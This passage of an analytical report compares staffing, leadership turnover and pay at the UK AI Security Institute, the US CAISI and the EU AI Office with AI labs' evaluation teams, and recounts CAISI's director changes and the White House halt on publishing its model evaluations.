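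So only some of the senior people were recruited from the labs. AISI says its technical staff have experience from industry, academic and non-profit labs, but does not give the proportions. A government may find it easier to attract a young researcher like Davies, whom a lab could have hired but had not yet, than someone several years into a lab career who holds shares in the company. The New York Times nonetheless reports that many of the staff gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies, and that some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty".

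Irving gave the fullest account of his reasons. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, with known problems left unsolved for years. He saw great value in making the risks and uncertainties public so that governments could decide what to do about them. His more personal reason was that safety work inside a lab also speeds up AI progress. He believed the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but he found the argument "uneasy to live in day to day".

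Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, also gave up money by selling his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 the New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. He called the choice "expensive" and said he didn't regret it.

These reasons all come from people who agreed to join, most of whom gave them while the institute was recruiting. The reasons show which arguments can persuade a senior researcher, but not how many researchers heard the same arguments and stayed where they were.

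### Who left

Rajkumar, the first researcher, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. He said only that he would keep working on global progress in AI.

The leadership turned over later. AISI's *Team* listed six leaders in about March 2025. Four of them had left the full-time posts they held then by November 2026:

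| Leader in March 2025 | Post then | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Director | Became the department's interim director general for AI in 2025 |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Stepped back at the end of September 2026; now vice-chair |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, later chief scientist | Announced in May 2026 that he was leaving to found a non-profit |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | "Former" research director by November 2026 |
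| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Still in post in June 2026 |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Still in post in June 2026 |

Irving gave family reasons for leaving. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that he was moving back to the Bay Area to start an organisation for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and that he would keep advising the institute. He called his role there his favourite job to date and invited other experienced research directors to apply for it.

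His essay gives an idea of what the institute lost. When he arrived, he spent about 80% of his advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he spent 80% of it helping most of the research teams with whatever they were doing. Someone who knows what every team has tried is harder to replace than a specialist.

In August 2025 Leung became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI while remaining chief technology officer, so the institute had only part of her time for more than a year before she left both full-time posts. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes her departure to personal circumstances. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She remains connected to the work as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to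 the government's AI Taskforce, but the vice-chair role does not include managing testers.

The institute has had three directors since it opened. Ilott, the founding director, left for a promotion in the department, and Beaumont replaced him in the autumn of 2025 but returned to GCHQ within a year. Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, took over in August 2026. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had been there since before the institute opened, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, although UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) presents him as another arrival. He was first the taskforce's head of safety and most recently deputy director of the research unit, where he led the technical research and evaluation teams. AISI now calls both de Zoete and Burnikell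 its directors, as it did when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November.

Burnikell's appointment matters more for continuity than de Zoete's, because Burnikell knows the testing work from the inside. But neither man's published career is in machine-learning research. In his leaving essay, Irving told younger researchers that the institute would give them world-class research leaders as mentors. Since then Irving has left and Leung no longer works there full-time, so the institute will have to find new leaders of that kind for the offer to hold.

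These changes coincided with political ones. The institute has served under three prime ministers (Sunak, Starmer and Burnham). UKTN described its parent department, DSIT, as "now scrapped" in August 2026, although the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT in November. No one has reported mass departures as a result.

The leaders whose moves are known went to a ministry, an intelligence agency, a non-profit and a think tank. No senior figure is on record as returning to a lab. That is mildly good news for the institute, but the government does not announce when a junior engineer leaves for a lab such as Anthropic. The only official count of leavers covers the whole of DSIT rather than the institute. It shows that 148 people had left the department since its creation, according to another undated answer on Parallel Parliament.

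The missing figure matters because it affects how many people the institute must hire each year to stay the same size. That number equals its headcount divided by the average length of stay. An institute with 100 technical staff who each stay for two years, roughly as long as Irving and Rajkumar did, must hire 50 people a year. If they stay for four years, it must hire 25. The UK institute's growth from 30 to 100 shows that it has so far hired faster than it has lost people, but that growth is compatible with either rate of loss. A "tour of duty" sounds closer to two years than to four.

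### How large are the labs' own teams?

The system cards that the labs publish with new models describe the tests and results but not the size of the team, which leaves only a few older clues about it.

Press reports in 2025 put Anthropic's Frontier Red Team at about 15 people. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on testing its models for dangerous capabilities had more than two dozen authors. The three figures measure different things. An author list includes people who helped for a month and leaves out engineers who kept the systems running. Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, counted long-term safety staff, only some of whom ran evaluations.

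All three clues are more than a year old, and the companies have grown a lot since. If their teams have tripled, as UK AISI's technical staff did between 2024 and 2026, each lab would now have roughly 45 to 80 people on this work. That is a guess, and it could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. Adding alignment researchers, the engineers who build safeguards and the staff who monitor misuse would probably bring each lab's total into the hundreds.

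On these numbers, UK AISI's technical staff is at least as large as any one lab's dedicated evaluation team, but this comparison overstates the institute's strength. AISI lists seven examples of its research areas, from cyber misuse to human influence, and also tests for chemical and biological dangers. Dividing 100 people evenly among seven areas gives about 14 per area, and some of those people build shared tools. AISI's staff also test models from several companies, while a lab's team concentrates on its own.

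GovInsider quotes a warning that public safety teams do not grow as fast as private AI research. With its new funding, the institute might reach 150 technical staff in a few years, but the labs can expand their teams without Treasury approval.

### Does a senior researcher add more in government than in a lab?

Irving argued in 2024 that he could have much more effect at the institute than in a lab's safety team, mainly because of where people were needed. He wrote that every part of AI safety was short of people, but that the shortage was worst in technical work close to policy, especially among senior staff. All but one of the people he consulted agreed. He thought it would be bad if all safety researchers worked near policy, but that at the time an additional researcher was more useful there than in a lab.

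This has some support beyond his own testimony. When a lab loses a good researcher, it can usually hire another, since it pays more and has the models. An institute that fails to attract the same person may have nobody else who knows how a lab gets the most out of a new system. In 2024, when the institute had about 30 technical staff, one such recruit could change what the whole team could test. A senior technical adviser in government also influences decisions that a lab employee does not. In Irving's first days at the institute, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

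Irving's account calls for some caution because AISI published his essay, which ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and because the people he consulted were not a random sample. Nobody can know what he would have achieved had he stayed at DeepMind. A researcher there can change how a model behaves before release, whereas a researcher at the institute gives advice that a company may ignore.

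Researchers who move to the institute also lose some access. According to the New York Times, the institute's staff do not receive information about how the companies train and create their top models. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if the companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Either way, the institute's staff have less access than Irving had at DeepMind.

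When Irving joined, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a lab, and that he was giving up research to advise. By the time he left, he had changed his mind, and in *Reflections on AISI* he called his earlier view "a bad take". He wrote that some work still goes most smoothly in a company, such as large-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or research that needs full access to the internals of the best models. But he argued that people in the labs easily come to see this work as the important part, and that groupthink narrows the strategies they try, leaving others for outsiders to work on.

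This is a good argument for leaving a lab but a weaker one for joining a government, because a non-profit can pursue neglected strategies just as well, and Irving went to one next. He acknowledged that the institute's work is sometimes good because the institute belongs to the government and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. The institute needs to be part of government to have access to ministers and classified knowledge, and early access to competing companies' models.

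For the narrower job of checking the labs' claims, Irving's original argument holds up best for people who know how to elicit a model's full ability, because the institute has few of them and a lab has many, and in fields where the institute takes responsibility for a danger. It holds up less well for research on how models work inside, where the access researchers have at a lab matters more than having one more researcher outside.

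## How far does government pay fall short of lab pay?

A technical recruit at UK AISI can usually earn up to £145,000 a year (about $194,000), and CAISI's usual maximum is almost the same. Senior technical staff in the labs' European offices earn roughly $241,000 to $422,000. On salary alone, a lab pays a senior person in Europe about twice as much as UK AISI does. Company shares widen the gap by an amount that depends on the company's future value.

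### UK AISI's pay

The AI Security Institute prints its pay bands in its job advertisements. *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, lists five pay levels for a post open to researchers from junior to principal level. Level 3 pays £65,000 to £75,000. Each level after that starts £20,000 above the previous one, up to a flat £145,000 at level 7. According to the advertisement, "most offers" fall within this range.

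Each AISI salary combines a civil service base rate with a technical talent allowance, which is added to bring the total closer to what technical people earn elsewhere. At level 3 the base is £39,850 and the allowance is between £25,150 and £35,150. At level 7 the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half of the total. AISI explains on its careers page that the allowance is part of the normal paycheck and that staff can spend it however they like.

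The split does affect the pension. The government contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. Take a level 3 post at £65,000, using the rates in the AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* (2026), an advertisement from March. The base was then £35,720, so the contribution was

£35,720 × 0.2897 ≈ £10,350

which brings the package to about £75,350. A contribution on the whole salary would have been about £18,830.

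By August 2026 the institute had raised the level 3 base by £4,130 to £39,850 and cut the allowance by the same amount. The salary for new recruits stayed at £65,000, but the institute's pension contribution rose by £1,200 a year to about £11,545.

The 28.97% contribution is worth most to people who stay, and is not equivalent to salary for a researcher on a short tour of duty. The main civil service scheme pays a pension for life, worth 2.32% of base pay for each year of service. Someone who spends two years at level 3 would earn a pension of about £1,850 a year, payable from retirement age. Someone who leaves before completing two years normally has to take a refund of their own contributions or transfer the money to another scheme.

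The cash pay bands don't seem to have changed since 2025. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a repost of an older advertisement from the institute, gives the same £65,000 to £75,000 for level 3. Prices have risen since, so the offer is worth less now.

These rates are already an exception, as the institute advertises its research posts as outside the government's pay framework for digital and data jobs, on the grounds that they require deep expertise in frontier AI. The £145,000 ceiling may reflect a different rule. From 2018 the Treasury required ministers to approve new public sector salaries of £150,000 or more, and a ceiling just below that would have spared the institute from seeking approval each time.

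### US pay

Most US federal employees are on the GS scale, which has 15 grades with ten steps in each. The top step of GS-15 paid $195,200 in Washington in 2025. This ceiling is national, so it also applies to engineers on the GS scale in San Francisco, where the labs pay far more than employers in most other cities. Britain has nearly the same ceiling in dollars, but the ceiling is less competitive in the United States because American technology companies pay more.

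NIST has some ways around the ceiling. It can appoint people to "senior level" and "scientific or professional" posts, for which the federal pay table went up to $225,700 in 2025, about 16% above GS-15. It can also use the excepted service, which covers federal jobs that agencies can fill without the usual competitive process. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to need one of these routes for its senior researchers and team leaders. Even the overall federal limit of $250,600, including bonuses, is about half the median pay that Mahmood gives for software engineers at AI companies.

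NIST also has a temporary authority to hire "critical technical experts". Senator Todd Young introduced a bill on 26 February 2026 that would extend the authority through 2035, according to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki, which lists no progress since then. The extension would let NIST keep hiring this way, but CAISI would still have to pay its hires from its own budget.

### The EU comparison and its method

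The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, pays less than either institute. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, put base pay for senior technical roles there at $52,000 to $109,000, against $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI. They argue that the AI Office's pay does not match that of other public institutions, let alone companies.

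The UK figures must include the technical talent allowance, because the highest civil service base salary in the 2026 advertisements is £74,605, or about $100,000. Including it is right, since the allowance is ordinary pay. Without it, the institute's range would be about $53,000 to $100,000, almost the same as the AI Office's, so the allowance accounts for nearly all of the difference between London and Brussels.

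The paper's range for the institute's pay, $126,000 to $175,000, may be based on a low exchange rate. At $1.34 to the pound, the range is about £94,000 to £131,000, which doesn't match the edges of any of the institute's bands. At about $1.20, it fits levels 5 to 7, which run from £105,000 to £145,000. If the paper used that rate, it understated the institute's pay, which would be $141,000 to $194,000 at $1.34.

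The comparison also leaves out that EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, and that many who move to Belgium for the job get a 16% expatriation allowance. The allowance would raise the top of the AI Office's range from $109,000 to about $126,000. Its technical staff would still earn much less than senior staff at UK AISI, but the gap is smaller than in the published figures.

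The lab pay figures are the weakest part of the paper. Gardhouse and colleagues took them from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees choose whether to post their pay. They used only reports from the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, mainly in London, Dublin and Munich. They estimate that senior technical experts earn $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000. This range combines cities with different pay levels and covers engineers in general, so the labs' evaluation staff may earn more or less. Gardhouse and colleagues also had to match lab jobs to government grades, and a "senior" engineer at a lab may have more experience than someone at level 5 of the institute. The range is good enough to show a gap of about two to one, but not to measure it precisely.

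The gap is wider for non-technical staff. The same paper gives $49,000 to $74,000 for policy roles at UK AISI and about $199,000 to $290,000 for policy and legal roles in the labs' European offices, roughly four times as much. Policy staff do not get the technical allowance.

### Government, METR and lab pay in dollars

METR may be a more useful comparison than the labs, because it does nearly the same work as the institutes and has no product to sell. It pays research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The bottom of that range is slightly above the top of UK AISI's.

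In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 plus shares. That salary is nearly three times the most that the UK institute usually offers anyone below its senior leaders, but it is for one leadership job in San Francisco and is a poor guide to what ordinary testers earn.

The table uses $1.34 to the pound, and the US federal figures are for 2025.

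| Employer and post | Yearly salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior technical | $52,000–$109,000 | 16% for many who move to Belgium |
| UK AISI, level 3 | $87,000–$101,000 | Pension contribution of about $15,000 |
| UK AISI, level 4 | $114,000–$127,000 | Pension contribution of about $18,000 |
| UK AISI, level 5 | $141,000–$154,000 | Pension contribution of about $24,000 |
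| UK AISI, level 6 | $168,000–$181,000 | Pension contribution of about $29,000 |
| UK AISI, level 7 | $194,000 | Pension contribution of about $29,000 |
| CAISI, top of the GS scale | $195,200 | Federal pension; bonuses, within a total of $250,600 |
| NIST senior scientific posts | Up to $225,700 | Federal pension; possible bonuses |
| METR, technical | $200,000–$340,000 | No shares, as it is a non-profit |
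| Labs' European offices, senior technical | $241,000–$422,000, some above $724,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 | Shares |

### What shares add

A lab usually promises a new employee shares, or options to buy them, and hands them over in stages, which is called vesting. Someone who leaves early keeps what has vested and loses the rest.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, lost all of his Anthropic shares. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic staff must work there for six months before any of their stock vests, and Coxon had been there for four, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still holds shares in OpenAI, where he worked before.

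The value of a share grant depends on how the company's value changes. Suppose a lab promises an engineer shares worth $400,000, vesting evenly over four years. At the starting price, that adds $100,000 a year to the salary. If the company triples in value before the engineer sells, the grant adds $300,000 a year, and if the company loses half its value, it adds $50,000. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, staff can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so they may not be able to use even valuable shares for a house deposit. Google's shares trade every day, so they are closer to cash for staff at Google DeepMind.

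In May 2026 Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $900 billion, 225 times its value at the start of 2023. Shares worth $10,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth up to $2.25 million at that valuation, depending on how much they were diluted when the company issued new shares to later investors. No government salary could compete with that. But someone who joins a lab now will not see the same growth, because another 225-fold rise would value Anthropic at more than $200 trillion, well above the yearly output of the world economy. So the researchers who gave up the most by working for government are those who could have joined a lab in 2023 or had already joined one. The New York Times wrote of pay packages worth millions, which probably consist largely of shares.

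### What makes up for lower pay, and what doesn't

Staff accept less money partly because they care about the work. Irving's reasons for joining, and Hogarth's line about competing on mission, suggest that the mission is enough to attract some people. But METR and some other non-profits offer much the same mission at a higher salary, so an institute needs to offer something that METR cannot.

The British institute offers early access to several labs' models, and its advertisements promise "ample compute" and work with national security experts. It may be the better place for a researcher who wants to know how the whole field is progressing, and neither a lab nor METR can match its direct line to the Prime Minister's office.

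The British institute also attracts staff by letting them publish, although that freedom is not secure in government. In the United States, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A scientist whose next job depends on published work loses a lot by joining an institute that cannot publish, and a higher GS grade would not make up for it.

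A short stay also limits the loss. Someone who gives up $150,000 a year in salary loses $300,000 over two years and $750,000 over five. Researchers whose lab shares have already vested can do this most easily, since they can live on a government salary for a while with little worry. However, the institute has to replace them sooner.

In principle, a government can also borrow people who stay on another employer's payroll. The Institute for Progress lists temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as a stopgap for CAISI. The law covers universities, state governments and some non-profits but not companies, so CAISI could not use it to borrow an engineer from Anthropic. The British institute takes people on secondment, and their benefits may differ from those of direct employees.

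London rents make the gap harder to bear. A level 3 recruit on £65,000 takes home about £4,000 a month after income tax and national insurance, before their own pension contributions, and the average private rent in London is more than £2,200 a month. A lab engineer in London faces the same rents but has much more left over. The institute lets staff work from government offices in cheaper places, including Darlington and Cardiff, and the pay bands in its advertisements do not vary by location. That helps people who are happy to live there, but most of the British AI industry is in London.

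Conflict-of-interest rules can force people to give up shares they already own. British civil servants must declare shareholdings that their official position could benefit and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. Hogarth sold his Anthropic stake and missed all of the growth that followed. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times. A researcher in Coxon's position, who had left one lab but still held shares in another, would face the same question on joining an institute that tests both.

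American law is stricter and makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a government matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. A tester with Anthropic shares could not simply declare them and go on testing Anthropic's models. Employees whom the government requires to sell can get a certificate that postpones the tax on their gains if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds, but they still lose any later rise in the share price.

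A career at a lab can also become a political liability. Collin Burns lost the directorship of CAISI after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Higher pay would not remove that risk for future candidates, and former lab staff are the people CAISI most needs for elicitation.

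### Is pay what limits hiring?

Governments and outside researchers often blame pay for the difficulty of hiring AI specialists. The evidence supports them only in part.

UK AISI's hiring record is the main reason to doubt that pay is a hard limit on growth. The institute more than tripled its technical staff between 2024 and 2026, and for at least the last year or so of that period it grew without raising its cash pay bands. Its red team advertisement also mentions colleagues who came from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

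The growth may instead reflect whom the institute can afford. A British doctoral student lives on a stipend of about £21,000, so level 3 pay is about three times as much. It is also well above what most researchers earn in their first university jobs after a doctorate. These recruits get a raise by joining the institute, even if a lab would have paid them more. An engineer several years into a lab career would take a large pay cut and lose unvested shares. Pay therefore probably limits the institute most in hiring people who have spent years getting the best performance out of new models. Headcount does not show that shortage because it counts recent graduates and veterans equally.

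Security vetting also limits whom the institute can hire, and higher salaries would not remove that limit. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a manager to run research programmes in its cyber team (*Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*), with the same pay bands as the red team post. The manager had to pass Security Clearance, a vetting level for people who handle secret material, and candidates normally needed to have lived in the UK for the past five years. The red team post was open to applicants of any nationality and required only a basic check, though the institute strongly preferred people eligible for a higher one.

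The EU AI Office pays poorly, and Gardhouse and colleagues also describe slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance the number of staff from each member state. Even so, the office had 125 of its planned 140 staff by late 2025, though many of them are lawyers, economists and policy analysts. The office differs from the British institute in both pay and rules, so comparing the two cannot show which matters more.

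CAISI's budget limits it more than the pay ceiling does. On the Institute for Progress's cost model, its $10 million would support about 13 people instead of 22 if it paid everyone $340,000, the top of METR's range. The true number would be a little higher, because rent and equipment costs don't rise with salaries. Lifting the pay ceiling without raising the budget would still shrink an already small team. CAISI's lack of a permanent leader and its recent departures, which the Associated Press reported in November 2026, would also put off candidates at any salary.

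Britain could afford to pay much more. Raising the average salary of 100 technical staff at UK AISI from £105,000, the middle of the institute's range, to £247,000, the middle of the range for senior staff in the labs' European offices, would cost about an extra £16 million a year, including employers' national insurance at 15%. That is a quarter of the institute's £66 million budget. The institute would need to spend less than this, since junior staff at labs earn less than senior ones. The obstacle is that testers would then earn far more than the ministers and senior officials they advise, which would be hard to defend in public.

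A cheaper option would be to pay lab salaries to a few people. Paying ten experienced elicitation researchers £247,000 each instead of £145,000 would cost about £1.2 million a year more. They would still give up shares, but they would earn about as much as at METR. This would also test whether pay is what limits hiring. If the posts stayed empty, the cause would have to be something else, such as vetting, access to models or the conflict-of-interest rules.

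## What happened to the US institute's staff after the change of government in 2025?

CAISI had roughly 25 employees in 2026, and nothing on record confirms that the Trump administration dismissed a large part of its staff. Most of the known departures were of leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director, left in February 2025, and two more directors started and left between April and July 2026. Since then the head of NIST has run the centre in addition to his main job. The staff have also lost much of their freedom to publish, and in October 2026 the White House was planning to move three senior officials into its own offices.

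### The institute at the end of 2024

Kelly had advised President Biden on economic policy before she took charge in February 2024. Two months later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed a leadership team. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) names five of its members. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, was responsible for testing models for national security risks. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, had directed an AI division at the University of Southern California, and Rob Reich, a senior adviser, was a political scientist at Stanford. Mark Latonero, who ran the international work, and Mara Quintero Campbell, who ran operations, had both worked elsewhere in the federal government.

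Only Christiano had a background in alignment research. He had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. He was the nearest American equivalent of Geoffrey Irving in London, and the two had written a paper together at OpenAI in 2018. The institute therefore had only one leader who knew how both labs and outside testers work, while the British institute had three research directors.

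The Commerce Department does not seem to have published a staff total for the end of 2024. The institute's appropriation was $10 million then and is the same now, enough to pay for about 22 people under the Institute for Progress's cost model. The British institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024.

### What the administration cut in 2025, and what it only threatened to cut

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Kelly left about two weeks later and afterwards joined Anthropic. There is no record of a senior leader of the British institute moving to a lab.

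The threat to the rest of the staff came later in February. On 21 February, Frazier (2025) wrote in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees from NIST, and cited an Axios report that the layoffs could "gut" the institute. Both claims describe planned layoffs.

The plan threatened the institute more than NIST's older laboratories, which had many more staff with full protection. Federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, when an agency can dismiss them with few formalities. The institute had done most of its hiring in 2024, so nearly all its staff, except those who had transferred from other parts of NIST, were probably still on probation.

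Still, the figure of 497 is a poor guide to how many AI specialists were at risk. Frazier writes of "hundreds of AI experts", but the plan covered probationary staff throughout NIST, including people working on semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS Act. If the institute had employed 30 people, all of them on probation, they would have made up only 6% of the 497.

NIST appears to have dismissed far fewer than 497 people in March 2025, and no published breakdown seems to show how many of them, if any, worked for the institute. Indirect evidence suggests that the institute kept its core staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026 and that the centre tests frontier models much as it did under Biden. Mahmood counted 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026, about as many as the budget can support. If the layoffs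 had emptied the institute, it would have had to rebuild within a year, which a government-wide hiring freeze made difficult until October 2025.

Some staff may also have left voluntarily. In January 2025 the administration offered most federal workers pay until the end of September if they agreed to resign. An offer like that appeals most to people who can easily find other work, such as engineers who can test frontier models. Nobody has said how many of the institute's staff accepted.

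### Seventeen tasks

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". The staff's work changed less than the announcement suggested, since national-security testing remained central to it.

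The White House then gave the institute's staff more work. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommends more than 90 policies and names NIST in over 25 of them, as NIST told its advisers in March 2026. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, 17 of the tasks belong to CAISI, ranging from the science of measuring AI to security research, voluntary standards and the analysis of foreign competition. The plan also calls for evaluations of Chinese models, to see whether they censor answers or repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI has 25 employees, or about three for every two tasks, and they also have to test new models whenever a lab is about to release one.

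CAISI tried to hire in December 2025, advertising for a research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 to join what NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* calls a "small, high-powered group". On 19 December NIST also invited outside experts to apply, and *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) repeated the invitation in March. People could join as federal employees or guest researchers, or work with the centre through a non-profit. CAISI wanted software engineers, AI researchers and specialists in cybersecurity, biosecurity and structural biology. At the end of March NIST was still asking its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

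NIST used direct-hire authority for a post on its team that attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses. Federal agencies can use this authority when they face a severe shortage of candidates, and it lets them skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. But a recruit may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. Under the older rules, an employee who completed probation normally stayed. After the threats of February 2025, a candidate with an offer from a lab would have good reason to worry about that requirement.

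CAISI also hires only US citizens, unlike the British institute. It has an office in San Francisco, where many people with the right experience are foreign nationals and so cannot apply.

When NIST updated CAISI's careers page on 30 September 2026, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund ended that day, the last of the fiscal year, and Congress had not settled the next year's budget, so CAISI may have had no money to commit to new posts. The British institute was not advertising technical posts in November either, but it had new funding coming.

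### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI, but he was out of the job within days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, and had researched how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the job. Commerce officials told Mitchell that he was still going through the paperwork when the department decided "to move in a different direction" and selected Chris Fall. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into his tenure. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried describes a director "hired and then fired within days". Commerce's version is more flattering to the department because it presents a dismissal as a change of plan, and three separate outlets contradict it.

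The reason was probably Burns's past work at Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after it learned of this, which is plausible given the politics of that month. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer reported more cautiously that the move was attributed only in part to hostility towards Anthropic. The administration was also inconsistent in its treatment of the company, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using its Mythos Preview model at the time.

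Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. He knew how government science works but had no known experience of building or testing frontier models. The centre therefore lost the prospect of a director who could judge his staff's elicitation work from his own experience in a lab.

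Fall resigned in July, and the Commerce Department confirmed it on the 20th. Nobody has publicly given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But the department's April statement, made when it needed to reassure people after Burns's removal, presented Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without mentioning a time limit.

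Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. The department told Axios that it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. Sixteen weeks later there was still no permanent director, according to ABC News.

SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, but names only Burns and Fall. The third is presumably Kelly, who left more than 17 months before Fall did, so "about a year" understates the period. From mid-April to early November 2026, the centre had a permanent director for less than half the time.

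### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. An unofficial news tracker, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), adds that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who ordered CAISI to stop publishing, and that the halt was to last until the government had carried out the executive order of 2 June. Labs would still submit their models, but most results would stay secret. The tracker's details need some caution, but Transformer also reported that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

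Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. Budd (2026) wrote that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones, including security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He accepted a role for the NSA, and asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". He argued from competition with China rather than safety, so critics of the administration are not the only people who want CAISI to publish. By August, other members of Congress were asking about the halt.

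The halt was partial. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, and NIST lists a CAISI assessment of it. An exception for Chinese models would fit the Action Plan, which calls for evaluations of them that the centre can publish. In October Scale AI released the chemistry test it had built with CAISI. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but it may have meant assessments of American models, or everything after the summer.

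Even a partial halt changes the job for staff. NIST still lists peer-reviewed papers among one CAISI team's products, but recruits cannot know which results the White House will let them publish. Outsiders also have fewer ways to judge how good the remaining staff are, which makes it harder for the centre to attract others like them.

### Closer to the White House

The centre also got new bosses between its two name changes. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The names of the three are not public, and neither the White House nor the department commented at first.

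A senior Commerce official quoted in the same report said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him. That would be April, the month Burns lost the job. Budd's June letter supports this account, because he addressed it to Kratsios and Cairncross and only sent Lutnick a copy.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI still formally answers to the director of NIST, but its senior staff may in practice have three or four people to satisfy, including Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump put in charge in October of coordinating federal AI work.

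The second new name, which included "Super Intelligence", affected the staff less than these changes did. By the end of September NIST was calling its recruits "SI research engineers", but it said the seventeen tasks from the Action Plan still applied.

Critics see the move to the White House as a loss of independence, and told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the move is part of a wider shift in which the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, and gives less weight to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

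Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The best argument for this view is that the centre had little influence where it was. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, and his office seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. It included the Commerce Department but not CAISI, according to NDTV.

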